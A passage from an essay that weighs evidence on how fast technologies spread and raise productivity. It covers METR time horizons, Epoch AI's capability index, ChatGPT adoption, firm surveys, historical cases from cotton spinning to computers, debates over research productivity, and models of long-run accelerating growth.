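The lag for 4G is short partly because it starts at commercial launch, when the technology was already finished. Solar power's lag starts with a laboratory cell that was far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply. The internet's lag would be 20 years if the count began with its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969. Electric cars were on sale around 1900, so dating their invention to a 1973 prototype makes their lag look shorter than it was.

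Fink and colleagues report that lags fell by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% for those invented after 1990. But the only technologies in the later group are three generations of mobile network. A phone company can often put new equipment on masts it already owns, so these networks are weak evidence of how fast something entirely new would spread.

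They also find that developing countries used 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones, but this figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people without a phone that can use it. They estimate that developing countries used mobile phones and the internet each about 43% as intensively as advanced countries. These two estimates probably understate use today because they draw on an older dataset that may miss much of the recent growth.

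A high price can slow a product's adoption even when everything else it needs is in place. Colour television used the same broadcasters and power supply as black-and-white, but an early set cost $1,000 in 1954, and colour television did not reach half of American homes until about 1972.

Families could connect to the internet within a few years because telephone companies had already spent more than a century wiring houses, and a computer could use the same line. In 2001, about four in five American homes with internet access still used dial-up. Chatbots later spread even faster to people who already had a phone or computer and an internet connection.

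## Artificial intelligence so far: capability, adoption and output

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text and can answer questions, write computer code and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks on its own. Steam and electricity each took decades to raise productivity, so weak economic results four years after ChatGPT's release would not show that AI had failed. Many figures about AI go out of date within months.

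### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

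chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 75% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of that length. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

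Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and since 2024 they have doubled every three to four months. The exact rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose to more than three and a half hours, although the model had not changed.

Progress surprised people who knew this data well. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. About five weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too low. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66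 hours, and at the recent pace a twelvefold increase of that size would take more than a year.

The range is wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. When it added a stronger Anthropic model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A chart that runs into days or weeks therefore extends the trend beyond what METR could measure with those tasks.

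Another weakness of the scale is that equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that models had almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the early growth in horizons. It can't explain the later growth, when horizons doubled about every four months, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later.

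METR also warns against treating the horizon as a measure of whole jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new employee rather than for someone who knows the project.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results from longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its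 staff considered none of the tests useful.

### Whether progress has accelerated

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines results from over three dozen tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been run on all the tests, so Epoch uses the models that were run on several to estimate how hard each test is, then gives each model one score. The scale is arbitrary, according to the website Globaia. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

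Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It later put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 about every 17 months.

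A steady gain in points is compatible with horizons that double at a steady rate, if the index works like a logarithmic scale. Together the two measures suggest that progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been fast but fairly steady since, which does not fit hyperbolic growth. But Epoch's scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and a few years of data cannot rule out another change of pace.

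### How models do at real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on real tasks, taken from the company's own research. It estimates how often AI agents, models that can use a computer and act by themselves, finish these tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
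| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what we would expect from METR's tests. On the example curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 75 to 86% of two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed under half, months after METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models.

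In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam also says the gap is growing, because the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend had predicted.

He is right about the level, but the evidence on the rate of improvement is mixed. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the two sets of tasks were similar, the length of task they could handle at that lower success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Models' ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving much faster than their ability to complete them reliably, which is what employers usually need.

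Kelly Hong of Epoch (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work and reached a similar conclusion about reliability. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Users, firms and hours

The table shows how many people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI figures collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

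| Date | Weekly users | Months since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 9 |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 6 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 8 |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 12 |

The number of weekly ChatGPT users doubled in eight months, then grew by half in the following year. Growth slowed unevenly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion in December, so growth may have slowed again, although the rounding makes it hard to tell. About one person in seven worldwide used ChatGPT each week, and roughly one user in twelve paid for it.

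The number of weekly users is a poor measure of how much people use AI, because someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any part of the business in the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) puts the share that had at about 18% at the end of 2025. It was about 22% in July 2026, up four percentage points since November on the same question. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. The bureau changed its method in late 2025, according to Conor Gowder's summary of Allen's note, so joining the new figures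 to the older, lower ones would show a misleading jump.

Other surveys give much higher shares. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes one, "Firm Data on AI", in which 69% of businesses in four countries reported using AI. Nearly 6,000 senior executives answered the survey between November 2025 and January 2026.

Firm size accounts for some of the difference. The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a national supermarket chain, while surveys of executives tend to give more weight to large employers. Suppose a town has one firm with 100 workers and nine with 5 each, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 69% of workers are at a firm that uses it. Neither share measures how many of those workers use AI themselves or how often.

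The evidence suggests that AI is used only lightly at work. "Firm Data on AI" found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and that over 80% of firms reported no effect on their productivity or employment in the previous three years. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults in August 2025 and found that about 37% of workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in their jobs. Workers used it for 5.7% of all working hours, including those of non-users, and saved time equal to about 1.6% of all hours. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also describes adoption in American firms as "widespread but shallow".

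### More code and saved time, but less extra output

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity.

One likely reason is that people remain a bottleneck, since they still have to decide what a program should do, check the new code and fix what breaks. AI may also write more code than a person would for the same feature, which would make activity a poor measure of progress. Downloads may have responded weakly because users have limited time to try new programs, however many there are.

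A similar gap appeared in Denmark. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and working hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but their pay and hours did not change measurably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The records did not measure output, so workers may have produced more without being paid for it, or they may have spent the saved time on less urgent work. The chatbots of 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

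People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Baslandze and colleagues find that executives perceive larger productivity gains than their firms' own figures show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. In that report, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier.

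*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and three colleagues, 2025) found that American manufacturers' productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points in the short run when they adopted AI. The study used Census data on tens of thousands of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The AI included systems that inspect parts with cameras or predict when a machine will fail.

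That simple comparison probably understated the loss, because stronger firms were more likely to adopt AI. After correcting for this, McElheran and her colleagues estimated a fall of as much as 60 percentage points. A loss that large would ruin many factories, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning structured ways of managing production, such as regularly tracking performance.

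Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than the others, which fits the J-curve. The comparison leaves out firms that adopted AI and then closed. It also provides little evidence about language models, because the data end a year before ChatGPT's release.

### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies have to build data centres and fill them with computers. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%.

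Those rates overstate the effect on American output, because many of the chips come from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million, because statisticians subtract imports. Rainey notes that chip imports subtracted from growth in the third quarter.

Construction also adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If a country spends $100 billion on data centres one year and $140 billion the next, the extra $40 billion adds to growth, before subtracting imports. If it spends $140 billion again in the third year, this spending adds nothing to that year's growth, even though the country is building as much as before. By contrast, when using AI improves how people work, they can produce more that year and in every later year.

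The boom has also pushed up prices. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report sharp price increases for memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Some of the growth in spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

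### Whether AI has raised productivity

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that came before generative AI spread. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects once firms learn to use it better.

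Other economists think AI's effects are already visible in productivity figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had thought that AI's benefits were not yet visible in national data, but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision.

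Part of Brynjolfsson's case came from revised job figures, which showed that employers had added far fewer workers in 2025 than statisticians first estimated. Such a revision can raise measured productivity growth without any change in output. If output grows 3% and hours grow 1%, productivity grows about 2%. If a revision then shows that hours did not grow at all, productivity growth becomes 3%. The new figure may well be more accurate, but it does not show that AI caused the improvement.

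Surveys of workers offer a rough check on the 1.3-point acceleration in productivity growth that Brynjolfsson described. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI was saving 1.6% of all hours 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If workers had turned every saved minute into output, AI would have added a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, less than half of the acceleration. Even that assumes no saved time was wasted, an assumption that The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* also singles out.

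The check is imperfect, because workers estimated their own time savings and AI can help in other ways, but it still makes the Federal Reserve paper's conclusion more convincing than Brynjolfsson's for 2025. The timing argument is weaker for later years, because AI could sustain productivity growth that began to rise for other reasons, and we couldn't separate AI's effect from those other causes using the national total alone.

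## Why the pace varies: the cases compared

The table gives approximate dates for nine technologies. The effect is whatever researchers could measure in each case, such as hours of labour for spinning, cotton prices for the telegraph, death rates for sulfa drugs, journey times for jets, and productivity for steam, motors and computers.

| Technology | Enabling knowledge | First working version | Wide use | Measurable effect | Plateau |
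|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, Britain | Craft skill, little science | Mid-1760s | By about 1800 | By 1780 | Slower gains after 1825 |
| Steam engines, Britain | Atmospheric pressure, 1643 | 1712 | About 1830 | 1850–70 | Smaller contribution after 1870 |
| Electric telegraph | Electromagnetism, 1820 | Late 1830s | 1850s | 1866–67 | The telephone later replaced it |
| Factory motors, US | Electromagnetic induction, 1831 | About 1883 | About 1919 | 1919–29 | Perhaps the 1970s |
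| Synthetic ammonia | Haber's equilibrium measurements, 1905 | 1909 | 1960s | From the 1960s | None yet in output |
| Sulfa drugs, US | Germ theory, by 1882 | 1935 | About 1937 | 1937–43 | Antibiotics largely replaced them |
| Jet airliners | Aerodynamics, by the 1930s | 1937 (engine) | About 1960 | 1958 | Speed, since about 1960 |
| Computers, US | Theory of computation, 1936 | 1940s | 1980s | Mid-1990s | About 2004 |
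| AI chatbots | Ways to train neural networks, 1980s | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2025–26 | Disputed | None yet |

The most common delay was between a working version and wide use. It lasted roughly 20 to 50 years in five of the nine cases, but more than a century for steam and about two years for sulfa drugs. Most of the delay came before wide use, since a measurable effect usually followed within about 15 years once many people were using a technology.

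The other gaps have no typical length. Newcomen's engine came 69 years after the discovery of atmospheric pressure, the ammonia apparatus came four years after Haber's measurements, and spinning machines needed hardly any new science. Jets stopped getting faster almost as soon as they were in wide use, but ammonia output has kept growing for more than a century. All nine technologies came into wide use, so the table can't be used to estimate how often promising technologies fail to do so.

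### Knowing why a technique works

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature that show why something works, and prescriptive knowledge includes practical instructions (Nobel Prize, 2025). In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr argued that people can find a technique by luck but struggle to improve or adapt it if nobody knows why it works.

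Jenner's smallpox vaccine, for example, led to no other vaccine for people until Pasteur found a more general method nearly ninety years later.

New techniques can also lead to new science, as Mokyr (2025) points out in *The Past and Future of Innovation*. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump, and Denis Papin made a model steam engine in 1707. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister greatly reduced the blurring and false colours in microscopes, which later helped researchers see bacteria clearly. A better instrument can therefore start a burst of progress in a field its inventor knew nothing about.

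Cotton spinning fits Mokyr's claim badly. Between hand spinning and Roberts's mule of 1825, the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell about 370-fold, with little help from science. Mechanics may not have needed a theory, because they could see a thread break and adjust the machine. Drug research poses the opposite problem. Researchers know far more about disease than they did in 1950, but they spent much more on each new drug in the decades that followed. Knowledge therefore does not guarantee that a technique will keep improving, even though ignorance can explain why one stalls.

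### Complementary inventions

In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that a general-purpose technology brings benefits only as its users invent things to go with it. Better motors make it worthwhile to design new factories, which in turn make it worthwhile to improve the motors. Neither motor makers nor factory owners are paid for all the benefit their inventions bring the other, so both may invest less than would be best for the two together.

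This explains factory electrification well, because manufacturers gained much more from rearranging their machines than from cheaper power. Fertiliser likewise became much more useful once farmers grew short-stemmed wheat, and airlines could use big jets because cities already had long runways.

Penicillin's slow start is harder to explain by missing complements, because the methods for purifying it existed years before Florey and Chain took up the problem. The explanation is also easy to fit to any outcome afterwards, by assuming that the complements were in place if a technology spread quickly and that something was missing if it spread slowly. It helps a forecaster only if someone can identify the missing complement beforehand.

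### Combining existing ideas

Crompton's mule combined the jenny with the water frame, and the railway combined the steam engine with iron rails. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on examples like these in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). If people have n ideas, the number of possible pairs is:

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs are useless, and someone has to find out which ones are useful. Weitzman concluded that people would eventually have more possible ideas than they could ever try, so growth would depend on how fast they could turn possible ideas into usable ones.

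BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst shows how quickly this limit can matter. Mittasch's team could test at most 100 materials a week. A list of 1,000 substances contains 499,500 pairs, and at that rate the team would have needed 96 years to test each pair in just one proportion.

Recombination does not explain why English productivity hardly changed between 1300 and 1600, when people already had ploughs, looms, mills and clocks to combine. Weitzman's theory could account for this if too few people had the time and money to experiment, but that shortage would then be most of the explanation.

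### New methods of invention

Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the first industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention". On this view, the revolution mattered more for raising the long-run rate of technical progress than for its immediate effect on productivity.

A small rise in the growth rate is hard to notice at first. A new machine might raise output by 10% once, while a new way of inventing that adds half a percentage point to growth every year raises output by about 10% after 20 years and about 65% after a century. This fits the slow growth of British productivity before 1830 and the much greater changes that followed. The industrial research laboratory is an even clearer case of a new way of inventing, since BASF used the same approach to develop alizarin, indigo and ammonia.

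But new methods can disappoint, as drug companies found when they used robots to test molecules. The effect of a better method is also hard to separate from that of a larger workforce, which may account for much of the growth of nineteenth-century chemistry. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) suggests that AI could be another general-purpose method of invention.

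### Gains that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon argues that some of the largest improvements in living standards cannot happen twice. People can move from farms to cities, bring running water indoors or replace horses with cars, but once nearly everyone has done so, there is little more to gain. Mother Jones (2012) summarises his view that strong twentieth-century growth came from electrification, the internal combustion engine and the thousands of innovations that followed from them, and that computers have produced less growth.

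Infant mortality fits this argument closely, because by 2001 even perfect medicine could have saved only about five more babies in every thousand in England and Wales. The plateau in travel speed also fits, although the limit there is mostly cost.

Lighting does not fit as well. In 1913, an observer who studied only filament lamps would have been right that they had little room left to improve, but wrong to conclude the same about lighting as a whole, because fluorescent lamps were still to come.

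Mokyr replies to Gordon that science builds taller ladders to reach higher fruit, and that the tree is still growing. This doesn't settle how many inventions are left to find. Mokyr also presents Eroom's law as evidence for the pessimists and says he can't be sure that progress will continue. Gordon's argument is strong for a particular gain with an obvious limit, but much weaker for the whole economy, because nobody can list the gains that have not yet begun.

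### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt to test this with numbers is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For computer chips, it follows Moore's law and assumes that the number of components on a chip grows about 35% a year. Sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by about 7% a year.

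Other fields show a similar pattern. Yields of major American crops grew a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. These figures are the paper's, as reported in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the paper's conclusion. For the whole American economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, which implies that research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year.

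These results depend on measuring progress as a percentage. If the number of components doubles every two years for 43 years, it grows about 3 million-fold. Each researcher in 2014 was therefore adding well over 100,000 times as many components a year as a researcher in 1971. The percentage is the right measure for asking what it takes to keep growth at 35%, but it does not show that researchers had become worse at improving chips.

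For whole economies, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity grows linearly rather than exponentially, so the percentage rate falls even when the yearly gain does not. *Is Growth Additive?*, a newer paper on the United States by Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, reports strong evidence for this pattern. If this is right, a falling growth rate need not mean that good ideas are running out.

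### The main objection to the measure

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth makes research look less productive. If plant breeders develop an excellent new wheat but farmers don't buy it, yields stay flat and the breeders' work looks like a failure by this measure.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to avoid this problem by counting patents. They linked American patents to Census records covering private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the same broad pattern, with research spending tripling and no lasting rise in the growth of sales per worker. But patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose about 2.6% in the late 1970s and about 4.8% by the 2010s.

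Because a rise in patents could just mean more trivial ones, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Asterisk reports that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken.

Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding the best firms. Suppose one firm produces 100 units per worker and another 200, and each has half the workers, so the average is 150. If good ideas raise both firms' output per worker by 5% but the better firm's share of workers falls to 40%, average output per worker drops to 147.

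Patents are an imperfect measure too, since many useful ideas are never patented, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period, while the share held by information and professional services firms rose to 66%. American courts made software easier to patent in the 1990s, which may explain part of that shift.

The objection is strongest for the whole economy, where regulation, competition and demand all affect growth. It is much weaker for chips, because the number of components on a chip does not depend on which firm gains customers. Some kinds of progress clearly need more research than they used to, but it is much less certain that this is true of ideas in general.

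### Two per cent a year since 1870

American output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, rising nearly 17-fold by 2014. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), lists electric light, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and personal computers among the inventions behind this growth. None of them visibly raised the growth rate for long.

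In 1995, Jones tested how well someone in 1929 could have used this trend to predict American output per person. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The prediction was off by only about 5%, although the forecaster would have known nothing of the Depression, the Second World War, antibiotics or computers.

This is the best evidence against describing growth as a series of technological bursts. The inventions may still have been important, since growth might have slowed without them. But anyone who expects a major new technology to raise American growth has to explain why electricity and computers did not raise it for longer.

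The line is steadier than technical progress was, because output per person also depends on how much people work:

growth of output per person ≈ growth of output per hour + growth of hours per person

Output per hour grew only about 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988, but if hours per person grew 0.7% a year, output per person would still grow 2%. Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017) explains that hours per person rose in the 1960s and 1970s as the baby boomers started work and many more women took jobs. But over the century before 1970, the typical employee's hours fell substantially, so output per hour must have grown faster than output per worker. Growth in output per person was therefore steady partly because changes in hours worked and output per hour happened to offset each other.

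Starting in 1870 also makes American growth look steadier. The blog Nintil gives average growth of 1.95% a year since 1870 but 1.76% since 1800, which implies only about 1.4% between 1800 and 1870. The United States was also the richest large economy for most of the period. Japan and much of western Europe grew far more unevenly, partly because they were catching up.

### How uneven fields add up to a steady total

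Growth can stay steady even as each technology's contribution rises and falls, if the technologies start at different times. Suppose each one adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth in its first decade, 0.6 in its second, 0.2 in its third, and nothing after that. If a new technology starts every decade, then from the third decade on, together they add 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1 point to yearly growth.

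Bottlenecks also smooth the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that doing more of one can only partly make up for doing little of another. A simple version with two tasks is:

1 ÷ total output = 1 ÷ output of task A + 1 ÷ output of task B

If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. Doubling task A raises the total to 1.33, a gain of 33%. Doubling it again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. Even if task A keeps doubling at the same speed forever, the total will never pass 2 unless task B improves. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix, a large table of numbers, very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

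Most growth in this model comes from using machines for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but existing machines had improved as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and describe their numbers as preliminary. The estimate is therefore much less certain than the general point that one fast-improving machine cannot sustain growth across a whole economy for long.

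None of this explains why the total should settle near 2% rather than 1% or 4%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew enormously while the growth from each researcher shrank, and that the two trends nearly cancelled out. That could be a coincidence, though some economists explain it with models in which the supply of ideas depends on population.

### Hindsight, chance and start dates

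Some apparent bursts of change may come from how people write the history. Historians begin a technology's history with the inventions that later proved important, which makes its development look more orderly than it was. A 1965 version of the table above might well have included supersonic airliners as the next stage of travel. A 1987 version would have shown computers in wide use with no clear effect on productivity.

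Random timing can also produce clusters. Suppose major inventions arrive by chance, at an average of two a decade. Over 200 years we should expect two or three decades with none, and about one decade with five or more. A historian would probably look for causes of these differences, although the underlying rate never changed.

A short delay can have a similar effect on growth. In the earlier example, with a new technology every decade, suppose one arrives ten years late, so that two start together. The total would then be 0.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.2 points over four successive decades, instead of a steady 1 point. Growth would appear to accelerate sharply if measured from the second decade, and to slow if measured from the third.

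Chance is a less convincing explanation when many industries change at once or a new pace lasts for generations. Philippon measures growth differently from most economists but still finds lasting changes in the size of the yearly productivity gain in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The American productivity surge of the 1920s reached nearly every major manufacturing industry. Chance might explain why the surge came in the 1920s rather than the 1910s, but it is unlikely to explain why so many industries sped up together.

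## Whether the long record of growth points to another acceleration

American output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, but over thousands of years the world economy has not kept to any steady rate. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, sets the two records side by side and asks which of them a forecaster should start from. On his long chart, world output once took about 100,000 years to double and now takes about 35. (Thirty-five years is the doubling time at 2%, which suits American output per person. Total world output doubled faster than that, between 2000 and 2019, partly because population was growing and poorer countries were catching up.)

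Researchers disagree about what kind of process produced the long record of growth. Michael Kremer and David Roodman describe a single process in which growth speeds up because the economy gets larger. Robin Hanson sees a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth before 1700 followed any simple pattern, and thinks the industrial revolution may have been a one-off shift to a different kind of growth. The first two views suggest that another acceleration is likely at some point, but the third gives no particular reason to expect one.

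For most of the period, the evidence consists of population estimates. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so researchers estimate output by multiplying population by a minimum income. The table uses the population figures that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, plus a modern figure for 2000.

| Period | World population, millions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
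| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.6% |
| 1900–2000 | 1,625 to 6,100 | 1.3% |

Growth was about 300 times as fast in the twentieth century as in the first five thousand years, but it did not rise steadily. It fell by more than half in the first millennium CE, when the Roman and Han Chinese empires collapsed.

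### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population can find more ideas, and everyone can share them because any number of people can use an idea at once. Before modern times, better techniques mostly increased the population rather than making each person richer, and the larger population then found new ideas faster. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calls this the ideas feedback loop.

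Kremer also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology by the time European ships reconnected them. The regions' levels of technology did roughly follow their size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The pattern is striking, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

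To turn the loop into an equation, let Y be world output and suppose that its growth rate rises with its size:

growth rate = a × Y^b

Here a sets the overall pace and b measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If b is 0, growth is exponential. If b is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, which is roughly what Kremer found for population over most of history. If b is 0.5, doubling the economy multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41. The amount that output rises each year is the growth rate times output, so:

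dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and adding up the changes from a starting output Y₀ gives, after t years:

1 ÷ Y₀^b − 1 ÷ Y^b = a × b × t

As Y grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero, and t reaches 1 ÷ (a × b × Y₀^b). But a × Y₀^b is just the growth rate at the start. Therefore:

years until output becomes infinite = 1 ÷ (b × current growth rate)

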